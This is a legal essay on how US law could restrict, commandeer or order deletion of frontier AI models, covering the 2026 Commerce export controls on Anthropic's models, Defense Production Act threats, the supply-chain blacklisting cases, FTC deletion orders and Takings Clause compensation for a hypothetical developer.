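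Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, applies to military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick's ban covered foreigners from every country, and he named no military-intelligence use. Commerce's best reply is that an agent of a listed country can open an account from somewhere else, and Lutnick did mention "diversion risks" when he later withdrew the order. The risk of diversion could justify a ban wider than the list of countries, but Commerce would still need some evidence of military-intelligence use.

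The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and permits "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. A frontier model fits that description better. But Commerce may control only exports, and it is far from obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything when it answered customers' questions.

Sending a copy of the weights to a server in another country is plainly an export. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If one of Tarn's engineers is a Canadian without permanent residence and she opens the weights file, Tarn has probably released the technology to her. A Canadian tourist in Boston who asks Tarn's chatbot to plan a trip is a much harder case, because he gets an answer but never sees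 the weights, the architecture or the code.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that such a user has received no release. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The treatment of ordinary software also counts against Commerce, because the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The House would probably not have passed the bill if existing law already covered such use.

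Commerce has two decent counterarguments. Foreign companies can distill a model by querying it in bulk, which transfers some of its abilities without anyone seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Commerce could also treat a model's individual answers as exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so working instructions for a controlled cyberweapon might qualify.

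Both arguments justify something narrower than what Lutnick ordered. The distillation argument supports limits on accounts that send suspicious volumes of queries, and the argument about answers supports a ban on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. An is-informed letter that told Tarn to keep its weights in the United States would therefore have a fairly sound legal basis, but a letter that barred every foreigner from its chatbot would not.

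Commerce had no better statute to use either. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses for sanctions, covers some cloud services, but it forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers.

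### Reasons, review and how the order ended

Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces twelve questions that four House members, two from each party, sent Commerce on June 18. The members asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence use, whether Commerce had held other companies' models to the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they read § 4817 as requiring before Commerce controls an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. No court has ruled on this dispute.

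One company, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. Legion, which is based in California and makes drafting software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order.

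There is still no ruling on whether cloud access is an export, and there may not be one soon. A developer whose main product is offline has a strong reason to negotiate with the Commerce Department, which can restore it, and little reason to spend months suing. Anthropic was not a party to Legion's case. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act, so a challenger can mostly argue only that Commerce had no such power at all or that it violated the Constitution.

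Commerce lifted the order in stages. A June 26 letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the letter also covered those organizations' foreign employees. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a filter that detects a certain kind of request, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days.

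In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define either condition, and Spencer Fane points out that he offered no notice, hearing or appeal if the requirement were restored. Commerce could have said on June 12 that the order would end once a government laboratory confirmed that the reported jailbreak no longer worked. The order ended in roughly that way anyway, but Anthropic would have known from the first evening what to work on.

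### Directing a model under the Defense Production Act

A government may want to use a model instead of stopping it. The main US statute for this is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Congress had most recently extended the Act through September 2026, so an official who wants to use it after that must first confirm that Congress renewed it.

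In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a February 24 meeting at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Act to make it serve the Pentagon without the restrictions.

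How much power the Act gave the government depended on what it wanted Anthropic to supply. Suppose the Pentagon and a bank both want to use a developer's model, but the developer has capacity for only one of them. The Act lets the president put the Pentagon's order first. Agencies use this priority power regularly, including for software, and nobody seriously disputes it.

It is less clear that the Pentagon could demand the same model without Tarn's contractual restrictions. The government would call this the same product on different terms, and could cite its power under the Act to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. Tarn would answer that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone, so the government is asking for a new product. The Commerce Department's regulations help Tarn somewhat, because they normally let a company reject an order for something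 it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. But Commerce can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government in this dispute, though presidents have hardly used it since the Korean War.

The government's authority is weakest if it orders Tarn to retrain the model without its safeguards. A retrained model looks like a new product, and James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make. Some agencies read the Defense Production Act more broadly, and the government could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has grown skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from vague text. In a similar dispute a decade ago, a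 federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the government unlock an iPhone. The government relied on the All Writs Act in that case, which only fills gaps in courts' powers, so it would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. Tarn could also argue that forced retraining makes it express values it rejects, but courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects choices about training.

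A contractual restriction can be hard to tell from a trained one. The California court found that the usage policy for the Pentagon's models was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, which would mean the Pentagon was asking for new terms. A federal appeals court in Washington later emphasized restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. To remove those, the Pentagon might have needed a new model, and the Defense Production Act would have been less help in getting one. An official drafting an order under the Act should have engineers determine which kind of restriction applies.

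A company that refused a formal order would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects it would comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief. He also observes that Hegseth didn't need a winning legal argument if the threat alone made Anthropic give way. Anthropic didn't give way, and Hegseth then carried out his other threat.

### The blacklisting cases

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then issued formal supply-chain designations under two statutes. These statutes govern what the government buys and what its contractors may use, but neither lets it take a model off the commercial market. Even so, Anthropic estimated the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The lawsuits over them are the best guide so far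 to how courts will treat a hasty order against an AI developer.

Anthropic won in California on August 27. Judge Rita Lin held that the statute in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, didn't apply to Anthropic. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. The Pentagon's four-page justification relied on the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic proved that it can't reach a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. If the Pentagon had disclosed its concern beforehand, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake.

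Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is useful to other developers because it relied on Anthropic's liberty and did not decide whether the company had a property right in its contracts. She applied a doctrine that covers cases where the government damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal benefit. She compared Anthropic's situation to a 1971 Supreme Court case about a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them alcohol. By the same reasoning, if an agency publicly labeled Tarn a danger to the country and barred it from federal work, Tarn would be entitled to a hearing even if the agency had not touched any of its property.

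A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also found no retaliation, because in its view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. It rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company respond.

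Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Her reading of the statute seems closer to Congress's concern, since few people would call an openly advertised safety restriction a form of manipulation. But the majority's reading is the law for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The Pentagon's exclusion therefore remains in force, while the California court's permanent injunction blocks the measures that Lin struck down.

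The two outcomes depended largely on the wording of the statutes, "an adversary" in one and "any person" in the other. Notice also mattered, because Lin found that Anthropic had no chance to answer the factual case against it before the government acted, even though Hegseth had threatened the company with a designation on February 24. The President and Hegseth announced their first measures on social media and offered no agency procedure for contesting them.

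### Powers written for AI

Export law and procurement law fit models badly because Congress wrote them for other purposes. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 is specifically about frontier AI, but it relies on cooperation. Spencer Fane describes it as providing for up to 30 days of government access to a frontier model before release, and for a classified process to decide which models it covers. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer may decline, at least formally. But Commerce shut down Fable 5 ten days later, and developers may not feel free to refuse after that. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers.

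An executive order can't create a power to compel that Congress never granted, so a binding shutdown power needs a statute. Shortly before the June 12 letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against favoritism. One proposal in Congress is called the AI Kill Switch Act. Any bill of that kind should define the danger, set a standard of evidence and give a date on which the order lapses, all of which Commerce left out in June. For Tarn, a reasonable version might allow an immediate 14-day suspension on written evidence of a serious risk. Tarn would get a hearing within the first five days, and the agency would have to persuade a judge before extending the order.

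Licensing would let an agency decide more in advance. The agency could refuse approval at any of Mark and Scher's three points: before training, before the release of weights and before API access. It is hard for a drafter to know when a developer acquires an interest that the Constitution's guarantee of due process protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a case about a professor whose one-year contract a university chose not to renew, the Supreme Court held that a person needs a legitimate claim of entitlement to a benefit, not just a hope of receiving it. Such a claim usually comes from a statute, a contract or some other existing rule.

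If Congress let an agency license any model it found to be in the public interest, Tarn would have little more than a hope of getting a license while its application was pending. If the statute instead required the agency to license every model that passed certain tests, Tarn could claim an entitlement as soon as its model passed. A license Tarn already held would be even better protected. The Supreme Court has required a hearing before a state suspends even a driver's license. The Administrative Procedure Act also generally gives license holders written notice and a chance to comply before they lose a license, unless they broke the rules willfully or public health or safety requires faster action.

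A developer would have a right to a hearing over a model it lawfully trained before the licensing law existed. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought several wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon without first asking for the government's national security review. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls had acquired its property under state law when the purchase closed, and that the government had to show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Similarly, if Tarn had lawfully trained a model before Congress required a license, it would be entitled to a hearing before it lost the use of the weights, though a fair hearing can still end in a ban. Whether the government must also pay is a separate question. A legislature that wants to give agencies more discretion should require approval before training, when the developer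 does not yet own a model.

### Deleting a model built on unlawful data

US agencies have also made companies destroy models, so far for misconduct with data. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, obtained such orders in three well-known settlements.

The Commission alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures and had used some of those pictures to develop its own technology. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled claims that their weight-loss app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In 2023 the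 pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled claims that facial recognition in its stores had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. It agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

Deletion makes sense as a remedy because a company that had to erase only the data would keep what it had learned from it. A fine might not help much if the model is worth more than the fine. But all three companies agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide how far the Commission can go when a company contests one. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Commission could not use one of its main powers to make companies repay money, because the statute mentioned only injunctions. A developer facing deletion would ask the court to read the Commission's powers just as strictly.

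The remedy is also much harsher for a frontier model. Everalbum's facial recognition depended on its users' photos, but suppose Tarn spent $1 billion on its model and only 0.1 percent of the training texts came from children's accounts that it had no right to use. Deleting the weights would destroy the whole investment. Tarn would offer to retrain without those texts, or to filter out any answer that reveals them. An agency could reasonably accept if the violation was an honest mistake and outside testers could confirm that the fix worked. If Tarn had taken the data knowingly, letting it keep the model would encourage other developers to do the same.

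Copyright law is another route. A US court may order the destruction of infringing copies, so authors who proved that Tarn's weights contain copies of their books could ask for it. They would first have to win the dispute over whether weights are copies at all. Neither route helps a regulator whose only complaint is that a model is dangerous. If Tarn obtained all its data lawfully, the regulator's power has to come from a safety statute.

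## Deciding whether a ban or pause requires compensation in the United States

Even when a safety statute clearly allows a regulator to stop Tarn's model, taxpayers may have to compensate Tarn. Under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. For a frontier model or a large cluster, taxpayers could have to pay billions of dollars.

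Courts first ask whether the developer had a property right in what it lost. If it did, they ask whether the government appropriated the property or eliminated all economic use of it. Either is normally a per se taking, which means the government must pay compensation regardless of other factors. Otherwise, courts apply the Penn Central test, which weighs the owner's economic loss, its investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. Courts would apply this test to most safety pauses, and owners usually lose under it.

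### What counts as property

Tarn's 20,000 chips are clearly its property. Its weights are also property, as trade secrets, for as long as they stay secret. It is less certain whether the Takings Clause protects patents. Musser notes that in 2006 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in compensation claims against the United States, barred patent owners from bringing constitutional claims over the government's infringement. But Judge Loren Smith (2026) held in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* that the clause does protect patents. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had warned in 2018 against reading its decision on canceling patents to mean that the clause does not protect them.

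Compensation for lost business is harder to get. Under Federal Circuit precedents that Smith discusses, the government does not have to pay for "collateral interests", which an owner loses because the government acted against something else. When the federal government took over airport security after the September 11 attacks, a screening company lost its contracts with airlines and received no compensation. An arms importer also received none when the government revoked its permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia. If a regulator shut down the cloud company's cluster, Tarn's lost processing time would closely resemble the screening company's lost contracts, so only the cloud company would have a serious claim. A license may entitle Tarn to a hearing before the government revokes it but not to compensation afterward.

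An owner's right can also have limits from the start. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the Justice Department issued a rule classifying bump stocks, devices that let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun, as machine guns. A 1986 statute had already banned machine guns, and the rule gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks. In *McCutchen v. United States*, Judge Taranto (2021) rejected the owners' claim for compensation, writing for the Federal Circuit. The ban was older than the devices, so owners never had a right to keep them if a valid interpretation of the ban covered them. Between 2008 and 2017, the government had stated in ten letters that certain bump stocks were legal, but it had publicly reserved the right to correct its mistakes.

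Taranto emphasized that the 1986 statute defined the banned weapon by how it worked. A broad law that lets an agency regulate in the future doesn't limit an owner's title in the same way. So if Congress banned models that can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack, and Tarn trained one afterward, Tarn would probably have no right to keep it and no claim to compensation. The general power over emerging technology in the 2018 export statute is probably too vague to have that effect. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. Their advice concerns due process, but it is just as useful against a takings claim.

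*McCutchen* assumed that the rule was valid. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* that it wasn't, because bump stocks are not machine guns. Other owners then revived their claims, which brought the dispute back to Smith.

### When the government takes the thing itself

The clearest takings are physical. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), New York required landlords to let cable companies install equipment on their buildings, in this case a cable and two small boxes. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking however little space it uses. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal program to support prices required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. The Court held that the government has to pay when it takes movable goods, just as it does when it takes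 land.

If the Pentagon took over Tarn's chips to run its own software, it would owe payment under *Horne*. A suspension is different because Tarn keeps its property and nobody else gets it. An order to delete the weights falls between these two cases, since Tarn loses the weights but the government doesn't gain them.

Judges disagree about whether an order to destroy property appropriates it. The trial judge in *McCutchen* thought it didn't, and Taranto left the question open. In 2020 a divided federal appeals court upheld Maryland's bump stock ban without compensation, partly because the state hadn't acquired the devices. Smith took the opposite view when he allowed a claim by Slide Fire, a manufacturer that said it had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $100 million in total. His ruling decided only that the claim could go forward,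 and it doesn't bind other judges. Still, an order to erase Tarn's weights closely resembles an order to destroy Slide Fire's stock. A regulator that only needs the model out of use could avoid this dispute by letting Tarn keep the weights offline, although someone might then steal them.

### When no economic use remains

David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then banned him from building houses on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted a finding that the lots had become worthless. It held that the government must compensate a landowner when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of the land, unless established principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited the intended use. The Court gave the example of a nuclear power plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government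 could order its removal without compensating the owner, even if the land had no other productive use.

A model found after training to be capable of causing a catastrophe resembles that plant fairly closely. But nuisance law mostly concerns harm that owners cause, and Tarn's customers or a thief, rather than Tarn, might cause the catastrophe.

It is unclear whether the *Lucas* rule covers anything besides land. In *Lucas*, the Court remarked that owners of personal property should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless, at least if the property's only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. It relied on *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which involved a ban on selling eagle feathers and objects made from them, even if the seller had obtained the feathers legally before the ban. The Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the objects, give them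 away or charge people to see them. *Andrus* is a good precedent for a ban on selling or exporting weights that Tarn may still run itself, but a weaker one for a ban on all use, because Tarn makes money by running the model.

Musser describes a case about tobacco companies' secret formulas in which two judges agreed that there was a taking, but one applied the total-loss rule to the formulas and the other would have limited it to land. Smith concluded that the rule can apply to intangible property, and let Slide Fire argue that the ban had wiped out the value of its patents.

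Even if the rule applies to weights, the loss has to be total. The Supreme Court has said that a 95 percent loss is not enough. If the order let Tarn keep using the model for supervised research, or sell a version without the dangerous ability, Tarn would probably have to rely on the Penn Central test.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court considered a 32-month pause on nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe. The agency that controls development there had imposed the pause while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The Court refused to call this a per se taking, because land recovers its value when a moratorium ends, but suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of a moratorium that lasts longer than a year. The decision helps a government that pauses a model while it runs tests or writes rules. But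 if Tarn's model will be obsolete in a year, a 32-month pause would have the same effect as a ban, because the model wouldn't recover its value when the pause ended.

A short-lived order can also count as permanent. The bump stock rule lasted about five years, but Smith treated the alleged taking as permanent because the government meant the ban to be permanent when it issued the rule. By that reasoning, an order that applies "until further notice" carries more risk for the government than one that expires on a stated date.

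### Earlier bans on dangerous or wasteful uses

The Supreme Court upheld some very costly bans long before it decided *Lucas*. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas when brewing was legal. The state then prohibited making alcohol for drinking, which cut the brewery's value from $10,000 to no more than $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a state doesn't take property when it validly prohibits a use that harms public health, morals or safety.

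*Mugler* applies well to a rule against letting a model help with cyberattacks, since Tarn would keep its other business. It supports a ban on a whole model less reliably. The Court warned in *Lucas* that a legislature can't avoid paying compensation merely by describing a law as preventing harm, since almost any law can be described that way.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered an owner to cut down his ornamental red cedars because they hosted a fungus that ruined nearby apple orchards. The owner got $100 toward the cost of felling them and kept the wood, but got nothing for the loss of the living trees. The Court reasoned that the state had to choose between two kinds of property and could save the kind it considered more valuable to the public. The owner had done nothing wrong, so the case helps a government that wants to destroy model weights because a thief might use them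 to attack a power grid. But Virginia knew that the fungus spread from cedars to apple trees. A regulator whose evidence was one disputed report of a jailbreak would have a much weaker claim that it faced such a choice.

The closest precedent for a pause on compute is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), a U.S. Supreme Court case about an October 1942 order that closed nonessential gold mines. The government wanted their machinery and miners for producing copper and other metals needed in the war. Mines had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop nearly everything except maintenance within 60. Small mines were exempt, and others could appeal on grounds of hardship. The order lasted almost 33 months, and the government estimated that it might have to pay the owners $30 million to $60 million if it lost the case.

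The government won. Justice Burton stressed that it had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and that it had made a reasoned decision that the mines were wasting scarce resources. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the Court should treat the order as if the government had taken possession of the mines and left them idle. He saw no reason why compensation should depend on whether officials physically occupied them.

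A government that idled data centers to save electricity for hospitals could rely on *Central Eureka* directly. It could also use the case to defend a safety pause, but the comparison is limited because the country was at war and gold left in the ground holds its value much better than idle chips do. If the government had seized the gold mines and run them itself, it would probably have had to pay, as it did after it took over a coal mine to prevent a strike in 1943.

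Some judges would turn these precedents into a general exception for the police power, the government's power to restrict property to protect public health, safety and welfare. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2021), Judge Evan Wallach would have rejected the *McCutchen* claim on that ground alone. Taranto saw a difficulty, because the Supreme Court has said that "public use" in the Takings Clause is as broad as the police power. If every use of that power were exempt, it is hard to see what the government would have to pay for. The exception therefore needs a limit, and the Federal Circuit hasn't set one for property acquired before the ban.

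### Weighing the loss, the expectations and the government's act

The Penn Central test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city refused to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court found no taking. The owner could still earn a reasonable return from the station and could transfer some of the unused building rights to other sites.

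Courts usually measure the economic loss by the change in the property's market value, and they often deny compensation even when the loss is large. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard in a residential area without paying the owner, who claimed that the value of his land had fallen from $800,000 to $60,000. In 2011 the Federal Circuit found that an 18 percent loss from a temporary restriction on an apartment building was not enough to require compensation.

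Expectations depend on the law at the time the developer invested. Tarn could argue that no statute required approval when it trained its model, so it reasonably expected to be free to sell the model. The government could answer that developers have warned for years that their models might become dangerous, and that the head of Anthropic has argued for a power to block unsafe ones. It would be odd for investors who heard those warnings to expect a market with no limits.

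The character of the government's action is the vaguest factor. The government has a stronger case when it applies a general rule to prevent harm than when it takes something for its own use or makes one company pay for a benefit that everyone gets. A rule covering every model with a certain dangerous ability is easier to defend than an order that names Tarn and ignores a rival's equally dangerous model.

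### An 18-day suspension

Suppose a regulator makes Tarn stop serving its model for 18 days, the same length of time that Commerce's controls on Fable 5 lasted in June 2026. Tarn keeps the weights, can still study them, and may resume serving the model once it fixes a flaw in its safeguards. The model is worth $5 billion and will be commercially useful for one year.

The weights are property, but the government has not appropriated them, because it did not copy them or make Tarn erase them. Tarn keeps some economic use of the weights during the suspension and regains full use afterward, so it can't rely on *Lucas*.

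Under Penn Central, the loss is about $250 million if the model earns its value evenly over a year, because 18 days is 4.9 percent of a year. Models may earn more when they are new. If this one earned a third of its lifetime value in its first 60 days and the order came at launch, the loss would be about 10 percent, or $500 million. Courts don't compensate an owner for lost profits as such, so Tarn couldn't claim the roughly $590 million in subscription revenue that it normally collects in 18 days. Tarn would also have had to pay for electricity and staff to earn that revenue.

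Tarn would almost certainly lose, because courts have denied compensation for losses far larger than 5 or 10 percent and the regulator acted to prevent harm. Its claim would be somewhat stronger if the regulator had no evidence, but the natural remedy for a baseless order is to have a court set it aside.

### A cluster that stands idle for six months

Now suppose Tarn owns a new $10 billion cluster that will be worthless in four years, and the government bans all use of it for six months while it writes safety rules. If the cluster loses value evenly over those four years, Tarn loses 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5 percent, of the cluster's value, which is $1.25 billion.

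The loss is smaller if the order stops only new training and lets the cluster serve existing models. If serving them brings in 60 percent of what the cluster would otherwise earn, Tarn loses the other 40 percent for six months, which is 5 percent of the cluster's lifetime value, or $500 million. The loss could also be larger than an even spread suggests, because chips may lose value fastest when they are new. If the first six months account for 20 percent of the cluster's lifetime value, a complete bar costs $2 billion.

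The government hasn't occupied the cluster, and under *Tahoe-Sierra* a six-month moratorium with a stated end is not a per se taking. Tarn would probably lose under *Penn Central* too, because even a 20 percent loss is modest by the standards of earlier cases. Its claim would be stronger if the government kept renewing the order. Under straight-line depreciation, the cluster would lose half its value after two years and all of it after four.

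Tarn's claim for compensation would be much stronger if government scientists used its idle cluster for their own work. The government had to pay for its temporary use of a General Motors warehouse during the Second World War, and it would have to pay for Tarn's computing time for the same reason.

### One model, one cluster or the whole firm

The percentage of value lost depends on what the court counts as the property. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a family wanted to sell one of its two adjoining riverside lots, but local rules prevented them from selling or building on it separately. An appraiser valued that lot at only $40,000 if nobody could build on it. But the two lots together were worth $698,300 under the rules and $771,000 without them, a loss of about 9 percent. The Supreme Court treated the lots as one property and found no taking.

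Suppose Tarn's $5 billion model can run only on the new cluster, so the six-month bar also uses up half of the model's one-year life. Tarn as a whole is worth $50 billion.

| What counts as the property | Value | Loss from the six-month bar | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | 50 percent |
| The cluster | $10 billion | $1.25 billion | 12.5 percent |
| The whole firm | $50 billion | At most $3.75 billion | At most 7.5 percent |

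The last loss is a maximum because adding the first two may double-count the part of the cluster's value that comes from running the model. Tarn would also like the court to consider only the six months of computing time, all of which it loses, but the Supreme Court rejected dividing property this way in *Tahoe-Sierra*.

When a ban is permanent, the choice between measuring the loss against the model and measuring it against the whole firm can decide the case. Measured against the model, Tarn's loss would be 100 percent, and it might win under *Lucas*. Measured against the firm, the loss would be only 10 percent. For a $2 trillion conglomerate that owned the same model, it would be 0.25 percent.

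The Court in *Murr* looked at how the law divides the land, the land's physical characteristics, and how the restriction affects the value of the owner's other property. These factors are hard to apply to chips and models. Tarn can sell its chips without its model, which suggests that they are separate property. But if customers moved to Tarn's older model during a ban, that model would gain value, and a court might count the gain against the loss. Measuring the loss against the whole firm seems wrong, because the government could then ban a rich company's model without paying but have to pay a small company for an identical one.

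### The best case for each side

Tarn would have its strongest claim to compensation if it were permanently ordered to delete a model that it trained lawfully and that passed every test the law then required. Congress passed the ban afterward, so *McCutchen* doesn't apply. Smith's ruling supports treating forced destruction as an appropriation, and deletion ends all economic use of the model. Tarn would argue that the public gains safety from the order and should share its cost, especially if the danger comes from criminals whom the government failed to stop. If the government spared a rival's model with the same abilities, Tarn could add that it alone bore the burden.

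The government would have its strongest case against paying compensation if it temporarily restricted one dangerous use under a specific statute that Congress passed before Tarn trained the model. Tarn would then own the model subject to the restriction. Even without an earlier statute, *Mugler* and *Miller* support stopping a proven danger, *Andrus* supports taking away some of Tarn's rights but not all, and *Central Eureka* supports a long pause for a serious public reason. In an emergency, the government may not have to pay even if it destroys property. In 1952, the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies after the US Army blew up their facilities in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese.

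The hardest case is a permanent ban on a dangerous model that Tarn trained before any specific law existed. The government would argue that the model resembles the nuclear plant on the fault line, and the result would probably depend on how well the government could prove the danger. If experts agreed that the model could help almost anyone make a pandemic virus and that no safeguard worked, Tarn should lose. If the ban rested on caution about what the model might do, Tarn would have a serious claim, although a regulator might still be right to impose the ban and pay compensation.

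### Why Tarn would normally get money and not an injunction

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property but requires it to pay the owner. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a township had required Rose Mary Knick to open a small graveyard on her farm to the public during the day. The Supreme Court held that she could sue in federal court without first seeking compensation in state court. It also explained that courts have no reason to block a taking when the owner can get adequate compensation afterward.

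If a federal agency issued the order, Tarn would normally claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, where Smith sits. If a state issued it, Tarn would usually have to seek money in the state's own courts, because states have an immunity that townships lack. In either case, Tarn couldn't keep its model running just by showing that a ban was a taking. It would need another argument to get an injunction, such as that the agency had no statutory power or had denied it due process. Burton noted in *Central Eureka* that an injunction is ordinarily the remedy for arbitrary government action. A takings claim could support an injunction if the law gave Tarn no way to get compensation.

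Tarn might be able to seek compensation even if the order exceeded the agency's authority. In 2024 the Federal Circuit allowed landlords to claim compensation for the federal ban on evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic, although the Supreme Court had found that the agency lacked the power to impose it. Smith applied the same standard to the bump stock rule. He also let Slide Fire seek the cost of destroying its stock, on the theory that an unlawful rule had made the company pay for work the government would otherwise have had to do. Tarn might use that theory to recover the cost of erasing its backups.

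Compensation can take years. Some bump stock owners sued for it in March 2019. On August 27, 2026, Judge Prost (2026), in *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. US*, dismissed an appeal because the trial court still hadn't reached a final judgment. A large company could probably wait seven years, but a startup whose only model was offline might not survive long enough to collect.

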